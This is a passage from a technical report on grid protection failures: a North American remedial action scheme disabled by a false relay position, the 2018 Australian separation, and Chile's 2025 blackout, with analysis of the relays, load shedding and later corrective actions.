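Overnight the flow stayed below the stub protection's threshold, so nothing appeared wrong when the line returned to service. Generation and flows in the region rose through the morning. By midday the current on Line A exceeded the threshold, and the breakers at Station A opened even though there was no fault.

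Line A tripped at a bad time because the stub protection could trip it only when the flow was high, which is also when losing a line does the most damage. The false input was harmless at low flow, when the region could most easily have coped without the scheme.

The false input at Station A disabled the defence against losing Line A and then caused the loss. Two layers of protection, like voting relays, are much less useful if one error can defeat both. Suppose Line A trips falsely on one day in 1,000 and the scheme cannot detect the loss on one day in 1,000. The two failures coincide on one day in a million if they are independent. But if one wrong relay position causes both, they coincide every time someone makes that mistake and the flow then rises far enough.

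Adding a voltage check to the stub protection would probably have kept Line A in service at midday, although the scheme would still have been unable to detect a real loss later. Labuschagne and colleagues describe a related arrangement for stations with breakers temporarily out of use, in which the protection trips only if the current indicates a fault and the voltage has also dropped. A severe short circuit pulls voltage down sharply, while ordinary load does not. GE's optional check on whether the breakers are closed would not have helped, since they were closed.

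Labuschagne and colleagues had warned three years earlier that manually changing protection around temporary connections increases the risk of misoperation. They worked for a relay manufacturer and proposed a newer kind of relay that adapts to such connections automatically. This relay removes the manual step but still reads switch positions from auxiliary contacts.

### The minute after Line A tripped

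When Line A tripped, the scheme was armed to disconnect Lines B, C and D, some generation and several large industrial customers, but it disconnected none of them. Line B stayed in service for another 58 seconds, until its own overvoltage protection disconnected it.

NERC does not explain why the voltage rose, though a likely cause is that a long line had lost most of its load. It also does not mention any action by operators during those 58 seconds. They would have had to work out that the scheme had failed and then decide what to disconnect. In San Diego, the utility estimated that its operators needed at least two minutes just to disconnect customers by hand.

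Generation and load in the area were now far out of balance, and more relays operated:

| Lines | What set off the relay | What the owner found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E and F | A power swing | A study would look for ways to make the relays less sensitive to swings |
| G | Frequency of about 61.7 Hz | A limitation in old relay firmware |
| H and I | Frequency above 65 Hz | Settings used nowhere else on the owner's system |

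In a power swing, groups of generators speed up and slow down relative to each other after a sudden change. The resulting rise in current and fall in voltage can resemble a short circuit. The relays on Lines G, H and I had defects that would not show at normal frequency, and a large grid almost never reaches 61.7 Hz.

A large part of the owner's system separated, customers lost power and generators tripped. One small area stayed energized as an island, supplied by local generation. The high frequencies show that at least part of the separated area had too much generation for its load. The scheme had been armed to trip generation, among other actions, and doing so would probably have reduced the surplus, but NERC did not publish a simulation of the event with the scheme working.

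### What the one-second limit costs

NERC describes the one-second limit as a security feature, a guard against unwanted operation. The scheme can detect the loss of Line A only within one second of its start. After that, it ignores the loss, however severe the conditions on the grid.

NERC does not give the designers' reasons, but two are easy to infer. Lines are often out for maintenance, and a scheme that kept treating an absent line as a new loss might trip generators and factories whenever someone worked on the station. A late response can also be dangerous, because engineers choose the scheme's actions for the state of the grid at the moment the line trips, and other relays may change that state within seconds. The S Line scheme in California, for example, operated ten minutes into a cascade and disconnected generators that San Diego needed.

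This reduces the scheme's dependability, because if a breaker signal arrives after 1.1 seconds, the scheme does not respond at all. On August 10 the area stayed connected to Line B for nearly a minute after Line A tripped, but the scheme could not respond during that time.

A longer limit would not have prevented this failure, though. The false position had been in place since the early hours, so even a ten-minute limit would have expired long before midday. The scheme needed a way to reject the false position, such as checking the current on Line A, since a line carrying heavy load cannot be out of service.

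### Armed but unable to act

An armed scheme is ready to act, but it must still detect the loss of the line before it does. The reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid, later found that the arming on August 10 was correct for the conditions. At the time, one of the scheme's inputs already showed the line as lost.

Anyone who checked only the arming that morning would have found nothing wrong. According to NERC, the transmission owner normally receives no indication when a scheme stops monitoring for a particular contingency. The rest of the scheme kept working, so until Line A tripped, nobody could have noticed from the scheme's behaviour that its response to that line was missing.

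Other important tools have also lost part of their function without the utility or its reliability coordinator knowing. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* records a 2018 case in which half of the contingency lists in a utility's control-room software were disabled. Someone running an office study had changed a display without realising that it also controlled the live system, and the utility found out only when its reliability coordinator called about one contingency. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describe an outage in November 2016 during which the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency in the Pacific Northwest, ran a remedial action scheme in a degraded state. Its dispatcher had applied a 650 MW limit to a power station instead of the transmission path beyond it, which left the path's limit at 1,300 MW. The agency had also left the scheme off the list it used for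 reporting outages, so it did not tell its reliability coordinator.

### The 2011 maintenance lesson

Six years to the day before the blackout, NERC published a lesson from the same regional council about a very similar error. *Special Protection Systems Maintenance Precautions* (2011) describes a scheme that trips generating units if a certain line is lost, because the generators might otherwise become unstable. During planned maintenance, workers operated a blocking switch for the line before the switch that disarmed the scheme. The scheme, still armed, registered the line as open and tripped units at the power station.

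In both cases a scheme registered a line in service as open. The 2011 scheme classified the line as newly lost and operated at once, although no operation was needed. The 2017 scheme, after its one-second limit, classified the line as having been out for a long time, and this prevented an operation that was needed.

The 2017 error was harder to find than the 2011 error, which became obvious immediately when generating units tripped during the work. In 2017 the crew could finish the job and put the line back into service without any sign of a problem.

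The remedies from 2011 fit the first kind of error much better. The owner put red tags above the switches, with instructions to isolate the scheme's outputs before touching its inputs. Isolating the outputs stops a false input from tripping anything during maintenance, but it would not have helped in 2017, when the false input remained after maintenance ended. The 2011 lesson also advised, more generally, reviewing the drawings and not assuming that every substation follows the standard sequence. The drawings had not shown that this substation's sequence was unusual. The 2017 technician made a similar assumption, relying on a switch's usual position during a line outage.

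### Corrective actions and the missing alarm

After the 2017 blackout, the owner corrected the multiplier and tested whether the part of the scheme that trips Line B operated quickly enough. It issued new relay settings for Lines H and I and reviewed the event with all its control-room and field staff. Staff already commonly checked a device's status before switching, but the written procedures did not clearly require it, and the owner committed to revising them.

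These measures make the same human error less likely. Only one item on the list, an alarm to show when a scheme stops monitoring an important contingency, would help operators notice the next false input, whatever its cause. The owner promised only that the viability of such an alarm "will be explored". NERC likewise only asked other owners to consider an alarm or status change for any contingency inadvertently blocked by means other than the scheme's master control.

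A scheme properly disables detection for any line that is out for maintenance, so an alarm that sounded whenever detection was off would sound often, and operators would learn to ignore it. An alarm that sounded only when detection was off and the line was carrying current would avoid most of these needless alerts. On August 10 it would have given operators several hours' warning.

A blackout in Wyoming and neighbouring states eight years later showed that deliberately disabling a scheme can also be dangerous. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) describes how the utility PacifiCorp prepared to take a 500 kV line out of service on November 13, 2025. A remedial action scheme would normally trip wind generation if that line were lost. To keep the scheme from operating during the switching, PacifiCorp disarmed it by raising the arming threshold above the actual flow, as its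 operating manual allowed. When the operator opened the line, voltage at one end fell to about 28% of normal in a third of a second, and an island formed and collapsed within six seconds. About 250,000 customers lost power, some for as long as 9.5 hours.

PacifiCorp knew that the scheme was disarmed, but the two reliability coordinators responsible for the region did not. One of them, RC West, had no alarm for a change in arming, only a white box on a display that changed from solid to empty. RC West's software correctly predicted dangerously low voltage and showed no generation tripping, but about 64 unsolved results in the area over the previous two months had weakened RC West's confidence in the tool. The other, SPP West, could not see the arming status and assumed that the scheme was available, so its study showed no problem. PacifiCorp had run its own study with the scheme disarmed,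 but nobody had switched on the low-voltage alarms for those substations since they entered service in 2020.

RC West has since decided to give certain changes in scheme status its highest alarm priority, and PacifiCorp intends to stop relying on raising arming limits by hand. WECC and NERC advise transmission operators to look for equipment whose status depends on a single data source and to add a second source where they can.

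## Australia, August 2018: a scheme set off by an event it was not designed for

On August 25, 2018, a remedial action scheme at Heywood, in southwestern Victoria, cut South Australia off from the rest of the Australian grid after lightning struck a tower more than 1,000 km away. The scheme received accurate readings and followed its settings. Unlike in the North American case a year earlier, no technician had left a relay in the wrong position. The scheme was designed for the loss of particular lines near Heywood, but those lines were working normally. The main account is *Queensland and South Australia system separation on 25 August 2018* (2019), by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid and wholesale market that join Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania.

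### One lightning strike, two separations

Queensland was exporting 870 MW to New South Wales, almost all of it over two 330 kV circuits that share towers. Each circuit has three conductors, one for each phase. The lightning raised the tower's voltage so high that current jumped across the insulators to the same phase of both circuits. Relays disconnected the two faulted conductors, and the remaining four could not carry that much power stably. Queensland's generators began to fall out of step with those in New South Wales.

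An automatic control should have reconnected the faulted conductors about a second later. At the Queensland end, the differences in frequency, voltage and phase angle between the two sides of the open breakers exceeded the control's limits, so it left them open. After another second, the voltage was falling and relays in New South Wales opened all six conductors in response. AEMO concluded that this protection had operated as designed, but that the design did not allow for the event.

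Under the N-1 rule, AEMO did not have to prepare for losing both circuits at once, and it had no evidence that lightning could trip both. The two lightning detection networks initially missed the strike because their filters discard isolated signals as probable errors, and there was no other lightning nearby. Analysts recovered the signal after an inspection found burn marks on the tower.

| Time | Event |
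| --- | --- |
| 13:11:39.2 | Lightning causes faults on both circuits |
| 13:11:41.2 | Queensland separates |
| 13:11:46.0 | Tasmania automatically disconnects 81 MW of industrial load |
| 13:11:46.8 | The scheme at Heywood separates South Australia |
| 13:11:47.6 | Load shedding starts in Victoria, then New South Wales |
| 13:11:48.1 | Frequency in those two states reaches its minimum, 48.95 Hz |

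### What the Portland scheme measured

The scheme at Heywood is called Emergency APD Portland Tripping, after the nearby Alcoa Portland Aluminium smelter. The smelter normally gets power through Heywood over 500 kV lines from Moorabool, west of Melbourne. The main link from South Australia also joins the Victorian grid at Heywood, so if the Moorabool lines fail, the smelter can be left connected to South Australia alone.

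This could cause South Australia's grid to collapse. AEMO counted 500 MW of the smelter's load as the largest load the grid might suddenly lose. On the day of the event, South Australia's own demand from the grid fell as low as 725 MW, according to *Further analysis of the (very rare) double-islanding events* (2018), an article on the Australian electricity market site WattClarity. The scheme therefore disconnects Heywood from Victoria's 500 kV network as soon as it detects a likely separation. AEMO's preliminary report (2018) describes this as a pre-emptive action to reduce the risk of frequency collapse in an isolated South Australia.

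The scheme operates when three measurements at Heywood cross their thresholds together, and it does not check whether the Moorabool lines are open. On August 25, each measurement crossed its threshold for a different reason.

| Measurement | Threshold | Cause if the Moorabool lines fail | Cause on August 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow arriving from Moorabool | Sudden fall of more than 280 MW | The lines stop delivering power | Extra power from South Australia replaces it |
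| Flow from South Australia | Sudden rise of more than 200 MW | South Australia has to supply the smelter | South Australia responds to a shortage elsewhere |
| Frequency on either line to South Australia | Below 49.7 Hz | The smelter overloads South Australia's generators | Frequency falls across the whole remaining grid |

(A second set of conditions replaces the last two measurements with a severe drop in voltage, but it played no part here.)

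When Queensland separated, frequency fell together in New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia. South Australia's generators correctly responded by producing more, and the extra power flowed towards Victoria. According to the preliminary report, the flow from South Australia rose from 165 MW before the lightning to 430 MW at separation. Since the smelter's demand had hardly changed, each extra megawatt from South Australia meant roughly one megawatt less from Moorabool. The generators' response therefore moved both flow measurements towards their thresholds. The rise of 265 MW is slightly less than the 280 MW the scheme required on the Moorabool side, but the flow figures were provisional, and AEMO verified that the operating criteria had been met.

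Part of the increase was an oscillation that the loss of Queensland set off on top of the steady rise. South Australia's large generators tend to speed up and slow down as a group against those in other states, about once every two seconds.

The recently built Tesla battery at Hornsdale also contributed to the rise. Its output increases by 100 MW for each 1 Hz that frequency falls, and South Australia's frequency had reached about 49.14 Hz just before the separation. This implies a contribution of about 86 MW, a third of the rise in the preliminary figures. By helping to slow the fall in frequency, the battery helped trigger the scheme. AEMO warned that larger and faster batteries would make a repeat more likely.

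Transpower, New Zealand's grid operator, discussed the event with AEMO and found that the scheme's design accounted for neither the oscillations nor a rapid response from Hornsdale (Security and Reliability Council, *Lessons for New Zealand from a 25 August 2018 event*, 2019). A WattClarity reader had offered much the same explanation before AEMO's first report came out, adding that the scheme was more than ten years old.

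As with the S Line scheme in California, two opposite situations gave the same readings. Comparing the frequencies in South Australia and Melbourne would have distinguished them, because the frequencies drift apart after a real separation but fell together on August 25. Checking the breakers on the Moorabool lines would also have worked, although the 2017 blackout in North America showed that a scheme can receive a false breaker or switch position. Either check needs a communication link, which can fail, whereas the existing scheme uses only measurements near Heywood.

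### How the separation affected the shortage

Victoria and New South Wales were already 870 MW short when the scheme cut them off from South Australia, which was exporting power to them. AEMO counts the additional loss as about 170 MW, the flow before the lightning. That understates the effect, because South Australia was sending about 430 MW when it was cut off, including the extra power its generators and battery had supplied in response to the emergency.

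South Australia now had too much generation, and its frequency jumped from 49.14 Hz to 50.46 Hz. In Victoria and New South Wales, frequency fell below 49 Hz, where load shedding begins, and relays disconnected 997 MW of demand. Two aluminium smelters lost 904 MW, including 282 MW at Portland, the plant the scheme is named after. The other 93 MW was lost by customers in New South Wales, including homes and businesses. Load shedding worked as intended, and frequency recovered to about 49.9 Hz. South Australia was reconnected after 24 minutes, and all customers had power again by 15:28.

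It is unclear how much of this demand would have stayed connected if the scheme had not operated. When South Australia separated, frequency was 0.14 Hz above the load-shedding threshold and had been falling at about 0.12 Hz per second. Unless the decline had slowed, load shedding would have started about a second later anyway. AEMO could not test this by simulation because it had too few models of governors, the controls that adjust a generator's output when frequency changes. It had a model for only one large generator running in New South Wales and for none in Victoria.

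### A larger loss in 2008, with no load shed

Queensland had last separated on February 28, 2008, when it was exporting more power than in 2018.

| | February 2008 | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply lost from Queensland | 1,091 MW | 870 MW |
| Other states separated | None | South Australia |
| Highest frequency in Queensland | 50.62 Hz | 50.9 Hz |
| Lowest frequency in New South Wales | 49.55 Hz | 48.95 Hz |
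| Load shed on the mainland | None | 997 MW |

(AEMO gives the 2018 minimum as 48.85 Hz in its own comparison of the two years, but as 48.95 Hz in its account of the event.)

The main change was in how conventional power stations responded to frequency. The Portland scheme cannot explain the whole difference, because frequency had fallen to 49.14 Hz before the scheme operated. Wind and solar farms cannot explain it all either, because they supplied only about 4% of the grid's generation at the time.

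A governor normally makes a generator produce more when frequency falls and less when it rises. Engineers measure the strength of this response by its droop:

R = (Δf / f0) / (ΔP / P)

where

- R is the droop;
- Δf is the size of the change in frequency, and f0 is the normal frequency, 50 Hz in Australia;
- ΔP is the size of the resulting change in output, and P is the capacity of the generators.

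A low droop means a strong response. Many countries require a droop of 3% to 5%. In Queensland, frequency settled 0.6 Hz (1.2%) too high, and large generators reduced their output by 6.9% of capacity, which gives a droop of about 17%. In Victoria and New South Wales, generators with about 12,100 MW of capacity added only 470 MW while frequency fell by 2%, so their droop was over 50%. With a droop of 5%, the same generators would have replaced all 870 MW after a fall of only about 0.2 Hz, if they had enough spare capacity.

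All but one of the large units running in Victoria were already at the maximum output they had offered to the market, so better governor settings there would have helped less than the formula implies. But spare capacity did not matter in Queensland, where generators only had to reduce their output.

Before the wholesale market opened in the late 1990s, many power stations routinely corrected frequency. The market introduced separate payments for this service, and only generators selected for payment had to provide it. Others widened the band of frequencies they did not respond to, or limited their response in other ways. AEMO told Transpower that generators had also been penalised for departing from their dispatch targets, the output levels AEMO sets, when they responded to grid conditions.

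Two units at Queensland's Stanwell power station were running at the same output and experienced the same rise in frequency. Unit 1, which still had its old controls, reduced its output much more than Unit 2, whose upgraded controls could limit the response to the amount the market had bought. Both units complied with the rules. AEMO contrasted the predictable generation of 2008 with "responses driven more by computerised control settings than known physical properties".

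The reserves that AEMO did buy through the market were often in the wrong place, because it bought them wherever they were cheapest and assumed the grid would stay connected. Of the 482 MW of reserve meant to raise frequency within six seconds, 260 MW was in Queensland and South Australia, which had surplus power once they separated from the rest of the grid. Queensland needed fast reserve to lower frequency but had none.

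### Automatic controls that moved the shortage or added to it

Basslink, an undersea cable, carries direct current between Tasmania and Victoria, so the two ends can run at different frequencies. Its controller compares the two frequencies and adjusts the flow so that both sides share a disturbance. When mainland frequency fell, the controller increased Tasmania's exports from 500 MW to 630 MW, the cable's limit. This helped the mainland but left Tasmania 130 MW short, although none of its own lines or power stations had failed. Tasmania's frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, where an automatic scheme disconnected industrial customers whose contracts allow it. They were the first customers in the country to lose power, almost a second before South Australia separated. AEMO judged that this scheme had operated as required, and the mainland gained more supply than Tasmania's customers lost.

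Every five minutes, the dispatch software calculates how much each power station should generate and how much power should flow between states. For the five minutes ending at 13:20, it set targets of 318 MW from Queensland to New South Wales and 164 MW from South Australia to Victoria, although both links had been disconnected since 13:11. The software therefore instructed power stations in Queensland and South Australia to generate power that could not be exported, which pushed frequency there even higher.

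A second AEMO system, which adjusts selected generators between these calculations, had a similar fault. It used the frequency in New South Wales as its reference for the whole mainland. Because that frequency was low, the system sent generators in Queensland and South Australia signals to increase output, even though frequency in their own states was too high. Operators had to set up separate control areas by hand, which took about seven minutes after the separation for South Australia and eight for Queensland. Reconfiguring AEMO's systems for a divided grid can take up to 15 minutes.

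Some power stations followed their dispatch targets almost exactly. Millmerran, in Queensland, had a target of 432 MW for 13:15 and was producing 434 MW while the local frequency was about 50.7 Hz. Its owner was complying with the rules, but the grid needed the station to reduce output.

Queensland's frequency stayed above 50.5 Hz for 608 seconds, eight seconds longer than the standard allows. Some solar farms then tripped, which happened to help. Their performance standards required them to stay connected for at least 600 seconds at that frequency, and their protection was set to disconnect them as soon as those 600 seconds had passed. AEMO objected that the standards set a minimum time for staying connected and did not require solar farms to disconnect afterwards. It warned that many solar farms with almost identical settings could trip together.

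The same dispatch problem had occurred when Queensland separated in 2008. After the 2018 event, AEMO recommended investigating whether its systems could reconfigure automatically. Until they could, the grid depended on power stations correcting frequency on their own in the first minutes, and fewer of them were doing this than before.

The state's small supply of local reserves also raised prices. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) found that all eight frequency services in Queensland cost more than $5,000 per megawatt for most of the period from 13:25 to 14:45. It attributed the high prices to the need to buy these services locally and found that strategic changes to generators' bids had not contributed.

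### The South Australian blackout of 2016

South Australia had also separated from Victoria on September 28, 2016, but the result was much worse because the state was importing power. A violent storm damaged transmission lines, and a protection feature disconnected turbines at several wind farms after repeated dips in voltage. Imports through Heywood rose to replace the lost generation until the overloaded link tripped (AEMO, 2023), and the whole state lost power.

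Load shedding could not prevent the island's collapse because frequency fell too fast, at roughly 6 Hz per second. The fall was faster because South Australia had lost a large share of its supply and had few heavy spinning generators running. On the Australian mainland, load-shedding relays operate in steps from 49 Hz down to 47.5 Hz. Frequency would take more than 12 seconds to cross that range at the rate recorded in Victoria in 2018, but at 6 Hz per second it takes a quarter of a second, barely enough time for relays and breakers to disconnect the first customers.

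The simulation models available to AEMO had not included the wind turbines' protection feature. Two years later, four South Australian wind farms stopped generating because of a different protection fault that was also missing from the models. According to Transpower, manufacturers had changed the settings remotely without telling the wind farms' owners or AEMO. The loss was small because there was little wind that day, and South Australia's wind farms were producing only about 7% of their capacity.

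### Later changes to the schemes

The owners of the lines between Queensland and New South Wales changed the reconnection control soon after the 2018 event. It now acts sooner and no longer compares the two sides first when the same phase fails on both circuits. This works only for flows of up to 850 MW, so AEMO limits exports from Queensland to that level when there is lightning nearby.

AEMO promised to review the Portland scheme by July 2019, aiming to prevent it from operating in similar circumstances. It also promised to review other schemes on interstate links by early 2020. Transpower decided to check how it maintained its own 35 schemes as grid conditions changed.

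The remedy for the type of failure that blacked out South Australia in 2016 was to act before the interconnector trips. AEMC (2018), a consultation paper from the commission that writes Australia's electricity rules, lists the options AEMO considered. AEMO preferred to upgrade an existing protection scheme and to limit imports through Heywood to 250 MW when destructive winds were forecast. It estimated a net benefit of $1.5 million to $10 million a year. In June 2019, the commission's Reliability Panel approved special arrangements for such winds, including the import limit (AEMC Reliability Panel, *Revoking the SA protected event*, 2023).

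The upgraded version, the Wide Area Protection Scheme, responds in three stages. Batteries first inject power to reduce the flow through Heywood (AEMC, 2023). If the flow is still too high, the scheme disconnects customers at chosen locations. If South Australia still falls out of step with Victoria, the scheme opens the link. The first two stages act while Victoria is still supporting South Australia's frequency, so they do not have to stop it from falling at several hertz per second.

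AEMO aimed to make the link less likely to trip after a sudden loss of up to 500 MW of generation in South Australia. GHD's *Protected Event* (2019) warned that a reliable trigger might take longer to develop than planned. In July 2023 the commission still described the older scheme as the existing one and predicted that its replacement would be more effective. It added that destructive winds would also require further measures.

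The AEMC Reliability Panel ended the special arrangements in September 2023, at AEMO's request. A 2022 rule had given AEMO broader powers to prepare for "indistinct" events, in which a threat such as a storm could damage any of several pieces of equipment. The AEMC's *SA black system review* had found that the 2016 blackout exposed the lack of such powers.

According to AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026), poor frequency control after an unplanned separation was still a risk in Queensland and South Australia in July 2026, though a shrinking one. New batteries had improved Queensland's own frequency response but had not made separation less likely, and the state's only alternating-current link to the rest of the grid was still the pair of circuits that failed in 2018. A second major line to the rest of the grid was expected to make separation less likely for South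 Australia. AEMO also warned that the fast response of batteries and similar equipment could still contribute to unintended operation of protection, and that a study confined to one network might miss the effect on its neighbour.

More schemes are coming. One built around the Waratah Super Battery in New South Wales monitors 36 circuits, and grid companies have proposed others to protect the two links to South Australia. AEMO now considers a remedial action scheme suitable only if it is simple to implement and adds no significant risk of misoperation or interaction with other schemes. Planners had proposed a complex scheme to disconnect large amounts of generation and load if new 500 kV lines failed, but later studies indicated that a simpler scheme, or none, might be enough.

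## Chile, February 2025: a repair that tripped a main line and load shedding that fell short

Chile's national grid lost all its load on the afternoon of February 25, 2025, after staff trying to restore a disabled protection function accidentally tripped both circuits of the main north-south line, which was healthy. Load shedding had stopped the fall in frequency in Australia in 2018, but it failed to do so in Chile. It disconnected small power plants along with customers, and other generators tripped earlier than they should have.

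The main account is the failure study *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025) by Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional, which directs the operation of Chile's grid. It puts the lost demand at 11,066 MW. About 98% of the population had no electricity, according to Cooperativa's *Coordinador eléctrico* (2026).

### How line differential protection works

Line differential protection (87L) compares the current entering a line at one end with the current leaving it at the other, which are almost equal when the line is healthy. A relay at each end measures the current and sends its readings to the other end over a communication link. A short circuit on the line diverts current, so the readings no longer match and the relays open the breakers. A short circuit elsewhere on the grid changes both readings equally, so they still match and the breakers stay closed.

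The relays must compare readings from the same instant, because alternating current changes continuously. They therefore correct for the time the data spends on the link. If that correction is wrong, a difference appears even on a healthy line:

I_diff = 2 × I × sin(180° × f × Δt)

where

- I_diff is the false difference, in amps;
- I is the current the line is really carrying;
- f is the grid's frequency, 50 Hz in Chile;
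- Δt is the timing error, in seconds.

The Chilean line carried about 1,800 MW just before it tripped. If its two circuits shared this equally, each carried about 1,040 amps.

| Timing error | False difference at 900 MW per circuit | False difference at 200 MW per circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millisecond | 330 amps | 70 amps |
| 2 milliseconds | 640 amps | 140 amps |
| 5 milliseconds | 1,470 amps | 330 amps |
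| 10 milliseconds | 2,080 amps | 460 amps |

The same timing error is therefore more likely to trip a heavily loaded line. Relay makers add safeguards, such as switching the function off when the link fails, but someone then has to switch it back on.

### A repair under heavy load

The line runs between the Nueva Maitencillo and Nueva Pan de Azúcar substations and belongs to Interchile, a subsidiary of the Colombian company ISA. Each circuit had two protection systems, both using the same model of Siemens relay. In system 1, the differential function was inactive at all four line ends because the main communications module had failed. System 2 was fully working over a backup link, so the line still had differential protection.

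At 15:15:41, while Interchile's staff were trying to recover the failed channel, the function in system 1 resynchronised and tripped both circuits. Breakers opened at the southern end of both circuits and at the northern end of circuit 1. An automatic control reclosed the southern end of circuit 1 after 1.3 seconds, but this did not restore the connection because the northern end was still open.

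Siemens warns in the relay's manual that the received measurements may not be exactly synchronised and that high circulating currents can then cause a trip. This matches the effect in the table and is the most likely explanation, but it has not been established. In March 2025 Interchile told the coordinator that it did not yet know why the function had operated.

The line was at 90% of its capacity, according to *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), a presentation by the coordinator's manager of electrical studies. Doing the same work at low flow would have made a false difference smaller and the loss of the line less harmful. But Interchile had reason not to wait long, because a failure in system 2 would have left the line with no differential protection.

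Staff could also have done the work immediately but more safely by blocking system 1 from opening the breakers, restoring the link, checking that the calculated difference was close to zero, and only then unblocking the system. NERC's 2011 maintenance lesson recommended a similar order, which would probably have prevented the trip in Chile.

The duplicate system did not prevent the trip either, because system 1 could open the breakers on its own. This arrangement improves dependability but reduces security. The second circuit did not help because the same repair affected the relays on both circuits. The grid met the N-1 rule, but that rule covers the loss of only one circuit.

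### Two islands in 1.6 seconds

Velar gives the total flow from north to south as 2,114 MW, which implies that a parallel 220 kV route was carrying about 300 MW. When the main line opened, that route had to carry nearly seven times as much. Power and voltage swung violently, relays opened the 220 kV lines, and after 1.6 seconds the grid had split in two.

| | Northern island | Central-southern island |
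| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the grid | 30% | 70% |
| Balance after the split | Too much generation | Too little generation |
| Time until collapse | About 4 minutes | 4 to 5 seconds |

If the 70% refers to demand, the central-southern island had about 7,700 MW of demand and lost imports equal to 27% of it. Its frequency fell quickly from 50 Hz, steadied briefly at about 48.5 Hz, then fell at roughly 0.3 Hz per second to 47.5 Hz, the level at which the grid code allows generators to disconnect. More generators disconnected, and the island lost all supply.

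Velar found that 1,450 MW of generation had disconnected earlier than expected. The failure study names three plants whose underfrequency protection did not comply with the grid code: the Pampa Camarones solar plant, the Nueva Renca power station and a thermal plant at the CMPC Pacífico pulp mill. It doesn't attribute the 1,450 MW to them. It also found that many owners had sent incomplete records or none, which made it harder to work out why their plants had tripped.

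The slow slide from 48.5 Hz suggests that the island came close to surviving. If its spinning machines had a combined rating of 5,000 megavolt-amperes and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the formula for the rate of change of frequency gives a shortage of 240 MW for a fall of 0.3 Hz per second. Doubling the assumed rating gives 480 MW, still only a third of the generation that disconnected early. The comparison is rough because, with those generators connected, frequency would have stayed higher and fewer load-shedding relays would have operated.

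In the northern island, automatic schemes tripped some of the surplus generation and briefly stabilised frequency. The failure study attributes the later collapse to high voltage, which disconnected power plants and customers one after another. Velar attributes the collapse to low frequency, but also reports that generators tripped on overvoltage before and after the split. Both accounts may be right, because losing enough generators to overvoltage would leave the island short of generation and lower its frequency.

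Velar attributes the high voltage to wind and solar plants that did not control voltage and to the loss of equipment that absorbs reactive power. Overvoltage played an even larger part two months later in Spain and Portugal, where load shedding could not correct it.

### Load shedding that disconnected generators

Load-shedding relays usually open a feeder, the local line that supplies a group of customers, along with any solar plants on it. The relief to the rest of the grid is therefore the feeder's demand minus its local generation. Take an invented feeder with 10 MW of demand:

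| Local solar output | Flow from the grid into the feeder | Effect of opening the feeder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 MW | Shortage shrinks by 10 MW |
| 8 MW | 2 MW | Shortage shrinks by 2 MW |
| 12 MW | −2 MW (the feeder exports) | Shortage grows by 2 MW |

To reduce a shortage by 100 MW, a plan would have to open ten such feeders at night, but 50 when each has 8 MW of solar output. If each has 12 MW, opening them makes the shortage worse. A plan that worked in a winter evening test could therefore fail on a summer afternoon even if every relay operated at its set frequency.

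The blackout happened on a summer afternoon, when distributed solar was generating more than 2.2 gigawatts (GW) on Chile's grid, according to *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* (Velar, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026). That was more than the line that tripped had been carrying.

The coordinator had instructed owners that load shedding should disconnect only demand. In August 2025, Peña reported in the newspaper *Diario Financiero* that a university team commissioned by the coordinator to study the blackout had found that the schemes also disconnected small distributed generators. This went against the coordinator's instructions, even if individual relays did what their owners had set them to do.

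Velar describes the load shedding as a partial failure but does not give the shortfall in megawatts. When the coordinator published the failure study in March, it was still asking owners for details of some schemes to determine how much those schemes had contributed to the collapse.

Owners can reduce the problem by putting the relay where it disconnects customers but leaves a small solar plant connected, although this is impractical for panels on customers' roofs. They can also measure the flow on each feeder and avoid disconnecting any that is exporting power. The coordinator has told small plants to check and correct their protection settings, and has asked owners for data on how their load-shedding schemes are arranged around distributed generators.

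### Simulating a grid that followed the rules

Velar and colleagues, all engineers at the coordinator, adjusted a computer model to match recordings from the day and ran two scenarios.

| | Recreation of the event | Full compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large generators | Trip as they did on the day | Stay connected as the grid code requires |
| Solar and wind inverters | Some disconnect during the disturbance | Stay connected through it |
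| Load shedding | Performs as it did on the day | Works correctly |
| Automatic tripping of surplus generation | Performs as it did on the day | Works correctly |
| Outcome | Total blackout | Total blackout likely avoided |

In Velar's earlier presentation the conclusion was firmer: the central-southern island "should" have remained stable.

Claudia Rahmann of the University of Chile led the university team, whose members came from three universities, according to Global Transmission's *Chile's CEN publishes independent technical report on nationwide power outage*. The team similarly concluded that both islands could have survived if generators had stayed connected and load shedding had disconnected only customers. In the north, wind and solar plants with the necessary controls would also have had to reduce their output as frequency rose.

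These simulations correct every known fault at once, so they don't show whether Chile's grid was safe or which correction would have been enough. They also assume that equipment belonging to hundreds of owners behaves correctly, but the investigations found that many owners had not complied. Assuming full compliance in planning could be as misleading as using the standard model of San Diego's island, which left out the generators that tripped in 2011.

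Another limitation is that Velar and colleagues used a model that tracks the size of voltages and currents but not their detailed waveforms, so it can miss very fast behaviour in inverters. They plan more detailed studies. The coordinator, which commissioned the university team, also had an interest in the result, because a finding that others' equipment caused the collapse supports its defence. But the team criticised the coordinator as well.

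### The defence plan of 2020

Chile had planned for the loss of both circuits. In 2020 the coordinator designed a defence plan against extreme contingencies, which called for an automatic scheme to split the grid into two islands. The coordinator confirmed the need for this scheme in a 2024 version of the plan, but the scheme was still not in service on February 25, 2025. The plan's load shedding was in service, and Velar and colleagues assessed how it performed that day.

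A deliberate split would have come sooner than the accidental one and avoided much of the oscillation. According to Velar, those 1.6 seconds of swings set off some of the load- and generation-shedding schemes before the islands had formed. However, a splitting scheme could not have replaced the imports the south had lost, or stopped load shedding from disconnecting solar plants. The university team found in simulations that the islands could have survived without a splitting scheme, so its absence was probably not decisive.

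Rahmann's team still called the delay "unjustifiable", because a different failure could have much worse consequences without the scheme. They were especially worried that the authorities had not acted on it. In the failure study, the coordinator treated the missing work as a possible breach of its instructions and left the effect on the blackout to later analysis.

Edison's unstudied San Onofre scheme is a reason to take some care when building another automatic separation scheme. Chile had the opposite problem, because its planners had studied a separation scheme but nobody had put it into service.

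### A control system that lost power in the blackout

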